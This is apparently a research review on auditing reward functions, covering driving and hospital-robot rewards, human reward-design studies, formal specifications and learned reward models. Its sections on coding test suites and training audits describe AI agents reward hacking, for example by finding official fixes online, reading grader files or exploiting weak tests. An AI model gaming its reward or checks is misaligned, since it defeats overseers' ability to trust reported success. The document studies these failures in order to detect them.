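Under even the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would score higher by driving than by staying parked. The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the usual rate for that age group by 37, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by road-safety standards. The others came from research projects, and the result shows that these rewards were poor statements of what people want from a car, not that anyone put a dangerous car on the road.

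One practical reason to use a small crash penalty is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves. An auditor would then need to check the final value and confirm that training reached it.

The hospital robot's reward code fails the same check. A prompt delivery earns about 16 points. A run that ends in the ward halfway along the route earns 3 points for progress and loses 10, for a total of −7. The robot breaks even when

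16p − 7(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.30. It would gain by setting off even if about 70% of its runs ended in the ward. A reviewer who saw `return -10.0` next to `in_ward` could easily take it for a prohibition.

The logical versions do no better here. The reward machine scores entering the ward and staying parked equally, so setting off is worthwhile whenever the robot has any chance of delivering. The formula doesn't distinguish the two outcomes either, because both violate it. To specify how much risk is acceptable, the hospital would have to add a number, such as a maximum probability of entering the ward.

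Knox and colleagues calculated returns without a discount, which is the usual way to state a task with a definite end, but the agents in nearly all the papers were trained with one. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, a crash at step 100 is worth about −18.3 and a success at step 200 about 1.3, so the agent will set off only if it expects to crash on fewer than about one trip in 15. An auditor should calculate both returns, since the undiscounted return describes the stated objective and the discounted return describes what the agent learns from.

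### Designers who judge one step at a time

Tuning rewards by trial and error is common beyond driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward that way. They then watched 30 people from four American research universities, most of them graduate students, design rewards by trial and error. All had studied or used reinforcement learning. They had an hour and received $40, plus another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

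The task was a game called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The game lasts 200 steps, and the agent scores a point for each step on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and set a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

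Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it achieved the highest possible true score in the game for every placement of the food and water. Of the 30 participants, 16 (53%) had submitted a reward that failed for at least one placement. Participants could have submitted the true score, a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it, but 97% added shaping.

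The main cause was judging each situation separately, which 83% of participants did. One of them set rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. Each number looks reasonable alone, but an agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 on almost every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there before it is thirsty again, and it loses 1 per step once it is both hungry and thirsty, so the best policy is to drink forever.

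Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up over a run. One who did described this trap aloud, then submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, which fails when the food and water are in opposite corners.

A reviewer who checks line by line whether each number in reward code is sensible would repeat the designers' mistake. Booth and colleagues didn't test reviewers, though, and a fresh reader might do better than someone trying to finish an agent within the hour. They also tested only one game. A real reward function is probably harder to get right than four numbers on a small grid, but people may think more carefully about a task they know well.

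Their other experiments show why training an agent is a poor way to check a reward. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by the agents' performance. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.07). One reward that gave poor results at 0.99 gave good results at 0.8. Checking rewards this way also misled the participants. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. An agent's good behaviour may therefore reflect a lucky match between the reward and the learning method, whereas the return on a fixed run depends only on the reward and the discount.

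### Comparing a reward's ranking with an expert's

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing reviewers. Eleven practitioners worked on the same game. Each saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs, with video clips, and then chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's wishes. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better in the game.

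With only the reward functions and the ranked clips, participants chose correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More than half did no better than guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The task is too different from the drawing experiment to compare this result with the formula readers' 65% accuracy there, though they also chose between two answers.

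In two other conditions, participants also saw a number called the trajectory alignment coefficient. It compares the expert's ranking of the runs with the ranking that the reward function gives, one pair of runs at a time:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the expert ties. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

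Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with the driving returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, which has an expected return of 4. The reward therefore ranks this risky car above the parked one, but most people would put the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

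The hospital's reward code does worse on four runs of its own. People would presumably rank a clean delivery first, then a robot that stays parked, then one that rocks back and forth in the corridor all day, then one that enters the ward. The code gives these runs 16, 0, 50 and −7 points, respectively. It orders four of the six pairs as people would and reverses the other two, for a score of 0.33. The reward machine scores 0.71 on the same runs because it puts the delivery first and ties the other three.

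When participants could see this score for both reward functions, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and 95% when they also had a plot of the two rankings. Both gains were statistically significant despite the small group. But participants only had to pick the reward with the higher number, and the "expert" ranking came from the game's true score, which also determined the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation works well in this game, but it is weaker evidence that people understood the rewards better, although nearly all of them felt that they did. The participants' times also exclude the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

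The score depends on which runs the auditor ranks. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from partly trained agents to get varied behaviour, and found that scores from 12 runs closely tracked scores from 1,200. A hospital auditor who ranked only the delivery, the parked robot and the ward entry would give the reward code a perfect 1, because the fault appears only when the rocking robot is included. Adding the run with the dropped tube would favour the code over the reward machine.

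Software can help find the missing cases. The program in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats the designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wants and keeps a range of other rewards that would also fit. It then proposes the new situations that would narrow this range most, which tend to be ones where the current reward leads to bad behaviour. In a simplified lane-merging task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen situations faster than the alternatives tested. The method needs a simulator and searches only among rewards built from features the designer supplied, six in this case.

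*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that would give an auditor more to work with from the start. Designers list their objectives and ask why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". They choose measurable outcomes for these deeper objectives, then set the weights by asking a person to compare pairs of invented runs. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. If the designers kept the answers, an auditor could see why each weight has its value and ask other people the same questions. However, the method skips any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones, so the answers can never contradict one another and a careless answer goes unnoticed. An auditor should therefore repeat a few of the comparisons.

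### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. A model writes several reward programs, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots. Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained robots and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so naturally.

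For a humanoid robot that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own hand-written reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing about. To check whether this was an accident of training, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward. Writing a bad run by hand and checking its reward takes little effort and no training.

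Watching recordings was a weak check on some tasks. In one, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A trained policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. Two raters' judgements of success correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but at 0.36 for care tasks like this one. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but an auditor of a care robot should ask for force measurements as well as video.

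### Test suites as reward code

When developers train a language model to write software, the reward code is often a set of tests. In a typical task, the model gets a code repository and a description of a bug, and earns a reward of 1 if its fix passes hidden tests and 0 otherwise. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the usual way to validate these tests is to check that they fail on the faulty code and pass on the official fix. In the driving audit's terms, this check compares only two trajectories.

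Tests that pass this check can still reject a correct fix, for example because they call an internal function that isn't mentioned in the bug report. They can also accept a wrong fix because they don't cover other behaviour that the fix breaks. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of accepting a wrong fix, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, for example by finding the official fix online.

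*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a widely available set of such tasks. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged each check in the tests against the bug report. If either flagged a check as possibly rejecting a correct fix, the models wrote a different fix that followed the report and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected a fix the model had judged reasonable. To show that the tests had accepted a wrong fix, the models had to produce a script on which that fix behaved differently from both the original code and the official fix.

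The models judged the tests of 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. In a cleaned set of tasks, 26% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong, and the models couldn't agree that another 37% were right. Two of the researchers reviewed samples without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with 33 of 45 verdicts that a check required something the report left open. Of 15 fixes the models called wrong, one reviewer agreed on 10 and the other on 12. The models' verdicts are therefore good evidence but not final, and a share somewhat below 55% would still be alarming.

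The researchers could also test their verdicts by running code. When they added the missing requirement to a bug report, the model they were training solved the repaired tasks about two more times in eight attempts, while its success rate on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

In a sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, against 20% of those that it sometimes solved. Trainers often drop never-solved tasks, assuming that they are too hard, but dropping them didn't help. The training method relies on differences between attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores 0. The harm came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and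 2.7 percentage points higher on two sets of unseen problems than models trained on the original tasks.

Auditors may find faults that make little difference to the trained model. Zhang and colleagues also added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrongly accepted fixes, and found no detectable change in scores on unseen problems. In a separate study of short programming exercises, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on either the original tests, about three per exercise, or about 105 tests per exercise. The two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points on unseen exercises, although the original tests inflated the reward by more than 8 points. The models were small and the training runs short, so larger models trained for longer might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

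The same study shows how an auditor can find weak tests with little compute. Before training, it sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The count predicted where the model would later earn undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But a careful review found that only about half of the rewarded solutions that failed the larger set were wrong. The rest failed because of faults in the larger set.

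Auditors can't easily confirm their findings by checking whether models pass the suspect tasks more often. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) tried this with the results of 134 models on a standard coding benchmark. Models solved 63.5% of the tasks that the audit marked as exploitable and 25.7% of the others. Most of the gap arose because the audit's attacker could exploit only tasks it could pass, and these were easier for models in general.

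Human screening doesn't eliminate faulty tasks. People checked every task in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark before its release. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI (2026) examined the roughly one quarter of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, and The Decoder reported that the company had withdrawn its endorsement of that benchmark.

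Repairing tests is slow too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an automated audit that flagged 387 of the first version's 731 tasks. Engineers revised these until about 700 tasks passed. A further round then flagged 200 tasks, after an AI agent and a human auditor compared the instructions with the tests and a model examined failed runs. Passing one audit may therefore mean only that the tasks were revised to satisfy it.

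The test files are also only part of the reward. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that whether a solution passes depends on the installed software, the network connection, and the time and memory limits. With the network on, an agent may download the official fix. With it off, a correct solution may fail because it needs a package that the official fix didn't use. An auditor therefore needs a copy of the whole environment, as well as the tests, to know what reward a solution would get.

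### Audits during training

All these audits examine a reward before or after training, but teams can also watch what earns reward while an agent learns. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide that favors rewards a program can compute, describes a search agent that earned reward for correct answers, plus bonuses for citing evidence and keeping costs down. The bonuses rose while the share of correct answers fell, and the total reward looked fine throughout. The fix was to multiply the bonuses by a factor that is zero when the answer is completely wrong.

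Verma recommends testing the reward on hand-made good, bad and near-miss examples before training, then logging each run in full, including the reward code version and the separate value of each part of the reward. With these records, an auditor can see which part of the reward grew and recalculate old scores under a corrected reward without retraining.

Checking every run takes a lot of resources, but partial checks can work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model on a digit-replacement task with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Without audits, reward rose while correctness fell. When a full check covered every accepted answer and the training corrected for the errors it found, the model reached 97.2% correctness, compared with 95.2% when only a quarter of accepted answers were checked. However, the task was tiny, and the full check was perfect, unlike most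 real audits.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) examined where to use a limited number of checks when training on programming problems. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, and checks worked best on problems where few attempts passed. Checking these problems removed reward hacking with half as many checks as choosing problems at random, but only when a caught hack scored lower than an honest failure. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and every passing attempt at some problem is a hack. If caught hacks score 0, all the attempts are equal and the model learns nothing from them, whereas a score of −1 teaches it to avoid the hacks.

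*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes routine audits of a training run that covered 147 environments. Every one to three days, the team searched tens of thousands of sessions for warning signs, such as attempts to read the grader's files. When many sessions had exactly the same score, the model had usually found one answer that always earned something. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team rebuilt what the model had produced and checked what it did. Reviewers in this kind of audit examine the agent's own runs, so they don't have to think of exploits like the rocking robot's themselves, but by the time they find an exploit, the agent has already begun to learn from it.

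## Formulas and programs compared: human readers and automatic checks

Auditors have found serious faults in reward code, but they never saw the same objectives written as formulas, so their findings don't show that code is harder to audit than logic. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the experiment with readers of Z and Java.

### The same system in Z and in Java

Snook and Harrison (2004), in *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification and its implementation*, tested whether people find a formal specification harder to understand than the program that implements it. Snook (2001) describes the work in detail in *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification*. The question came from interviews at five companies that used formal methods, where one engineer said that specifications were no harder to understand than code.

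Snook wrote a short Z specification of a road layout, in which vehicles move along roads and across junctions, and then a Java program with the same structure. Neither contained comments, because English explanations would have hidden any difference between the notations. The 36 readers were second-year computing students who had taken courses of similar length in formal methods and in Java. Each student received one of the two texts at random and described in English what it represented and what one named part of it meant. A marker who did not know which text a student had read gave one mark for each of 22 points that the answer mentioned.

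The 18 Java readers averaged about 8.9 marks and the 18 Z readers about 8.3. Z readers earned marks slightly faster, at 0.49 a minute against 0.46. Snook resampled the students' scores 20,000 times to estimate the true gap, and found with 95% confidence that Z readers in general would score at least 75% as well as Java readers. Based on this experiment, a large disadvantage for Z is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

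Both groups earned only about 40% of the marks. The questions were very open, so students may have understood more than they wrote down. Still, an auditor who could explain only 40% of a text in either notation would not be ready to approve it.

After the experiment, Snook discovered three errors in the Z specification. Two were small slips, such as a name with spaces where Z requires underscores. In the third, two parts of the specification used another part as if it were a function, and there was no obvious correction. None of the Z readers commented on any of the errors, and Snook assumed that they had correctly guessed the intended meaning. Such guessing is harmless in a comprehension test, but an auditor who reads past an error to the intended meaning will approve an objective that rewards something else. The students were not asked to look for errors, so the result does not show how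 many they could have found.

The errors went unnoticed because Snook had tested the Java program by running it but had only read through the Z. A program that checks Z for this kind of mistake later accepted a corrected version. Formal notation makes such automatic checks possible, but they catch mistakes only when someone runs them.

The close match in structure between the Z and the program is the experiment's main strength, because it isolates the effect of notation. But it also removes an advantage that supporters claim for specifications, that they can be shorter and more abstract than code. Experienced users of formal methods told Snook that the Z looked as if it had been derived from the program. The students also had to explain what a text meant, not judge whether it captured what somebody wanted, a harder task at which many readers of STL failed.

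### Evidence from English rules and machine-written assertions

Carew, Exton and colleagues (2005), in *Preliminary Study to Empirically Investigate the Comprehensibility of Requirements Specifications*, used Java in place of a formal specification, based on Snook's result. Eight postgraduates answered ten multiple-choice questions about how Irish elections transfer surplus votes. Four read the legal text and four read a Java version. The median score was 6.5 for the legal text and 3.5 for Java. The median time per correct answer was 4 minutes for the legal text and about 9 minutes for Java.

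The difference in speed was statistically significant, but the difference in scores was not. The paper reports a p-value of 0.58 for the scores, but its test statistic implies about 0.06, so 0.58 is probably a misprint. The legal text was much shorter, and the Java readers had to switch between six files. With four people in each group and such unequal texts, the pilot cannot separate the effect of notation from the effect of length.

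A larger experiment suggests that readers' tendency to approve faulty specifications isn't limited to logic. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that a language model had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. Here, the conditions described what a correct output should look like. Each programmer judged ten assertions. The incorrect ones would have rejected at least one correct output.

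The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Kaufman and colleagues give an example of a subtle error. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair with equal values, so it rejects the correct answer for a list that contains 5 twice and no other close pair.

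English explanations brought no overall benefit. Inaccurate explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and programmers who read them were more confident than those who had no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked and often compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause, a check that the hospital's original formula would pass.

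Asking readers for their opinion would not reveal this problem. In *SpecSyn* (2026), people who had studied the verification tool Frama-C rated machine-written specifications about as highly as reference ones. These ratings show that the specifications looked convincing, but not that the readers would have noticed a wrong one.

### Length, structure and vocabulary

The layout of a specification can affect comprehension more than its notation does. Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997), in *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*, gave 65 students the same Z specification of a company telephone directory in one of three layouts. Students averaged 20.5 marks out of 60 with a single block of 110 lines, 26.7 with six sections of about 20 lines, and 27.5 with 18 smaller sections. Splitting the block into six sections raised scores by about 30%, and splitting it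 further made no significant difference. Switching from Z to Java in Snook's experiment raised scores by about 7%, but the comparison is rough because the tests were different.

Diagrams also help readers. Razali, Snook and colleagues, in *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, tested 41 students on models in B, a formal notation related to Z. The students earned 0.75 marks a minute with a version that combined diagrams and text, and 0.66 with five pages of text, even though they had spent about nine hours learning the text notation and one hour learning the version with diagrams. Reward machines are easy to draw as circles and arrows, so diagrams might make them easier to understand too.

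Vocabulary also matters. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 participants wrote compliance rules in LTL, in a query language for streams of events, or with ready-made patterns. The rules written with patterns were the most accurate. A pattern lets the writer name a common relationship, such as "this always follows that", without building it from G and F.

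Much of a formula's appeal also comes from what it leaves out. The corrected hospital formula fits on one line because it contains no distances, progress bonus or reward sizes. A programmer can leave out the same things:

```python
def satisfied(run):
    delivered = any(s.has_sample and s.in_lab for s in run)
    trespassed = any(s.in_ward for s in run)
    return delivered and not trespassed
```

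This function gives the same verdict as F(sample ∧ lab) ∧ G ¬ward on every finite run. Many programmers would probably find it easier to read, though none of these experiments tested that. Comparing the formula with the hospital's ten lines of reward code is unfair to code, because those lines also set the robot's reward per metre, which logical systems usually set in the training configuration.

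Structure may matter to machine readers as well. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) examined language models that derive formal models of a system. Their reliability depended on how the specification was organised, not on whether it was written in code or in TLA+, a formal specification language. However, a Claude model had written the source code, which may have made it easier for other Claude models to read.

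### Checking a formula by computer

A human reader has to imagine runs, but a program can search all of them. Reviewers can use software to settle three questions about an LTL formula:

- **Can any run satisfy it?** Suppose somebody adds a rule against carrying tubes in the laboratory, G(lab ⇒ ¬sample), to the corrected hospital formula. No run can now satisfy the whole. The robot would never earn its reward, and engineers might blame the learning algorithm.
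- **Does every run satisfy it?** The clause G(lab ⇒ F lab) looks like a demand that the robot return to the laboratory. It is true of every run, because F includes the present step.
- **Do two formulas agree on every run?** If they don't, the software can return a run on which they differ.

Take F(sample ∧ F lab) and F sample ∧ F lab, which are both plausible translations of "get a sample and go to the laboratory". Any run that satisfies the nested formula also satisfies the flat one, because it contains both events. The software therefore only has to look for a run that satisfies the flat formula and violates the nested one:

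(F sample ∧ F lab) ∧ G(sample ⇒ G ¬lab)

The part after the middle ∧ is the negation of the nested formula. It means that once a tube is in the tray, the robot is not in the laboratory at that step or any later one. The run must still include a laboratory visit, so the visit must come before a tube is in the tray. The shortest such run is {lab}, {sample}.

A program can find it by tracking which requirements remain after each step. After {lab}, the robot still has to pick up a tube and obey the G rule. After {sample}, only G ¬lab remains, and a run that stops there satisfies it. The reviewer then has the much easier task of deciding whether a robot that visits the laboratory before picking up a tube should earn the reward.

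The same check on the hospital's original and corrected formulas returns the run {sample}, {lab}, in which the robot picks up a tube and arrives at the lab without it. This is the dropped-tube run shortened to two steps. Automatic feedback on single runs barely helped participants in the drawing experiment, but this kind of check finds a run that the reader hasn't thought of.

Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding whether an LTL formula can be satisfied is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. If the formula's only temporal operators are F and G, as in the hospital example, the problem is NP-complete, so a correct solution is quick to check but may be slow to find. Comparing two formulas is about as hard, because it requires checking whether any run satisfies one and not the other.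 The usual method builds an automaton whose size can double with each extra operator. With ten operators, the automaton can have thousands of states, which an ordinary computer can search quickly.

Software that compares formulas treats symbols as unrelated unless someone specifies how they are related. It might report that two formulas differ on a step labelled {lab, ward}, even if the robot cannot be in both rooms at once. A reviewer can exclude such steps by adding G ¬(lab ∧ ward) as an assumption. But if the two areas overlap at a doorway, that assumption would hide a real difference.

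Timed formulas are harder to check. Over continuous time, satisfiability is undecidable for logics that can require exact delays, such as an alarm exactly 5 seconds after a door opens, so no program can give the right answer for every formula. If every time window has some width, such as 4 to 6 seconds, the problem becomes decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

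Engineers usually avoid this difficulty by sampling. If a controller measures the distance to the ward ten times a second, G[0,600](d ≥ 2) becomes 6,001 comparisons, which software can handle. But a robot moving at 1 metre a second covers 10 centimetres between readings, and the check ignores what happens in that interval. Two STL formulas can also be true of exactly the same runs and still give different rewards, because robustness scores depend on the units.

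### Checking reward code by computer

Reward code can contain any computation, so Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, limits how far it can be checked automatically. If a question about what a program computes has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for all programs. No tool can therefore decide, for every possible reward program, whether it ever gives a robot reward in the ward, or whether two programs always give the same reward.

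Most reward functions are much simpler than the theorem allows for. The hospital's function has no loops, and each call takes one of only six paths through it. A constraint solver, which searches for values that meet a set of conditions, can examine every path. A reviewer might ask whether the robot can profit by moving and then moving straight back with the same tray contents. Let d₁ and d₂ be its distances from the target before and after the first move. If it neither enters the ward nor delivers, the two moves together earn

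0.1 × max(d₁ − d₂, 0) + 0.1 × max(d₂ − d₁, 0) = 0.1 × |d₁ − d₂|.

This is positive whenever the distances differ, so the solver could find the rocking exploit by returning an example such as d₁ = 10 and d₂ = 9, without a map, a simulator or a trained agent. If the programmer removes the max, the two terms cancel, and the solver can prove that no pair of distances makes the sum positive.

Such proofs are always possible when the code only adds numbers, compares them and multiplies them by constants. Multiplying variables together can make the search very slow, and with functions such as sines, an answer isn't guaranteed in general. If the code calls a neural network to detect the ward, the reviewer usually has to treat the network's output as an unknown yes or no.

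The larger difficulty is that an agent collects reward over a whole run, which may last 1,000 steps. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, explain bounded model checking, which explores every feasible execution up to a chosen limit. If an execution breaks the stated property, the checker returns the input and the path that led there. They use CrossHair, a tool that searches Python programs for such violations. The rocking exploit appears within two moves, but a check limited to 50 moves would miss a fault that takes 300 to appear.

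Property-based testing takes less work. The tester writes a rule, for instance that a move and its reverse never earn a positive total, and a program checks it on many random inputs. Random positions would break this rule almost immediately. But if a fault affects only one input in 1,000, 100 random inputs have less than a 10% chance of revealing it.

Software can check a reward machine without limiting the length of a run. The hospital's machine has only four states, so a long run must revisit states the software has already explored. Comparing it with another four-state machine means checking at most 16 pairs of states, each with eight possible sets of labels. Software can also find any loop that earns a positive total on each pass, which is how a rocking exploit would appear in a machine. The computation needed for these checks grows only polynomially with the number of states and label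 sets.

The advantage of logical objectives here comes from their limited memory, not their symbols. A reward machine is a small program, with one variable for the current state and an if-statement for each row of the table. A programmer could write the hospital's machine in about ten lines of Python, and the same complete checks would apply. Those checks stop applying when the code does arithmetic on distances or stores an unlimited history.

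Reviewers can also compare a machine with a formula. Given the hospital's machine and the original formula, the software would return the run {sample, lab}, {ward}, in which the robot enters the ward after delivery.

### What no tool can settle without a second statement of intent

The software could produce the dropped-tube run only because someone had written the corrected formula. Given only the original formula, the software would have reported that some runs satisfy the formula and others don't, which is true of most faulty objectives. The solver also needed a reviewer to state that going out and back should earn nothing.

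Often no statement of the intended behavior exists. Yuan and colleagues examined about 200 bugs in Python code from each of two language models. More than 80% were visible in a plain-English rendering of the code. Of these, 44% to 47% arose because the original request was incomplete and the model filled the gap with a plausible guess. No formal tool could have detected such a guess from the request, because the request did not cover the point.

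*SWE-Proof* (2026) identifies several properties of a specification that are hard to check automatically, including whether the specification matches the original request. The paper describes these properties as "claims about the relationship between a formal object and an informal one".

A second formal statement helps only if it doesn't repeat the mistake in the first. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how often that happens. It describes a system that uses language models to turn programming problems into specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For each problem, the system produces one definition of a correct answer that suits proofs and another that a computer can run on test cases. Attempts to prove the two equivalent exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems (1%), all of which had passed the tests and a review by language models.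 Experts then read 300 of the problems and found nine errors (3%) in which the two definitions agreed but both misstated the problem.

References written by people can also be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 problems in which a specification counts as correct if it is provably equivalent to a human-written reference. The audit flagged 80 of the references, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

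The second statement should therefore come from someone who works from the original request and hasn't seen the formal text. Similarly, *SWE-Proof* has an AI agent describe a concrete case in which the specification and the request disagree, for example because the specification permits behaviour that the request forbids. An agent that wrote the specification is poorly placed to do this because it has already settled on a reading of the request.

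In a hospital, a nurse could provide the second statement by describing ten runs, five that should earn nothing and five that should earn the full reward. Ten runs cover far less than a second formula would, but the nurse can describe them without learning any notation.

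## What can be found out about a learned reward model

The nurse's ten runs are also a good test of a learned reward model. Someone can film them, feed the clips to the network and check whether the five good runs score higher than the five bad ones. Each score takes a fraction of a second, so an auditor could test thousands more clips. But the objective isn't written in any file in the system, so the auditor has to infer it from other evidence.

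### Comparisons, instructions, weights and scores

The hospital could hand over the pairs of clips with the raters' choices, the instructions the raters followed, the network's weights, and a way to score new clips.

The comparisons show which situations the raters judged. If only 12 of 5,000 pairs include a clip of the robot in the ward, the model learned the penalty for entering it from very little evidence. An auditor can also look for pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the same route at the same speed with and without a tube, because these show most clearly how much that difference affected the raters' choices.

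The instructions matter because they influence the raters' choices, which are all the network learns from. Raters told to look for "the better delivery" may favour speed more than raters told to look for "the run you would want on your ward". The form of the question may also have an effect. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that most of the reward models they studied distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones when the question was about the best thing ever. They suggest that asking raters only for the better of two answers, and never the worse, may make reward models less sensitive to harmful answers. They also complain that developers document their training data poorly, which makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to a cause.

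The weights are millions or billions of numbers, none of which stands for a rule. The scores are easier to use but have no fixed zero. The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every clip of the same task would not change them. A score of 2.0 for a clean delivery can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other clips of the same task.

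Someone who read every comparison would still not know what the finished model rewards. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, whose biases can carry over. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) adapted Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2 with identical comparisons and settings, then scored one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships lower. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. About 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to reduce it substantially. Two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, although their training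 method may have preserved more of the original language models.

### Attribution and altered inputs

An attribution method maps which parts of a single input most affect a network's output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, were among the first to use such methods on rewards. They examined the reward directly because an agent's failure doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the agent learned badly.

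In one experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from two images, one before each move and one after. Predicting it correctly requires both images, because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. But the attribution map showed that the network's prediction depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to output 1 if no goal was visible and 0 otherwise.

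They tested the guess by editing the images. With the goal erased, the network output about 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals on the grid and the agent standing on one of them, it output about 0. An auditor could similarly edit a clip of a good delivery to erase the tube from the tray halfway through. If the score stays the same, the learned model has the same dropped-tube flaw as the original formula.

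But a fault in the scores may not affect the agent. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on the faulty reward in a version of the grid with two goals, and these agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The fault would matter if the grid contained an object that deleted every goal, because the agent would get more reward by reaching that object. Attribution maps don't distinguish these cases because they give every change in the score equal weight. Swapping the scores of the two best outcomes can change the best policy completely, even though doubling every score has no effect on it.

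The methods can also miss faults, since someone still has to think of the edit that exposes them. Michaud and colleagues warn that the methods are "not guaranteed" to reveal problems and could create a false sense of security.

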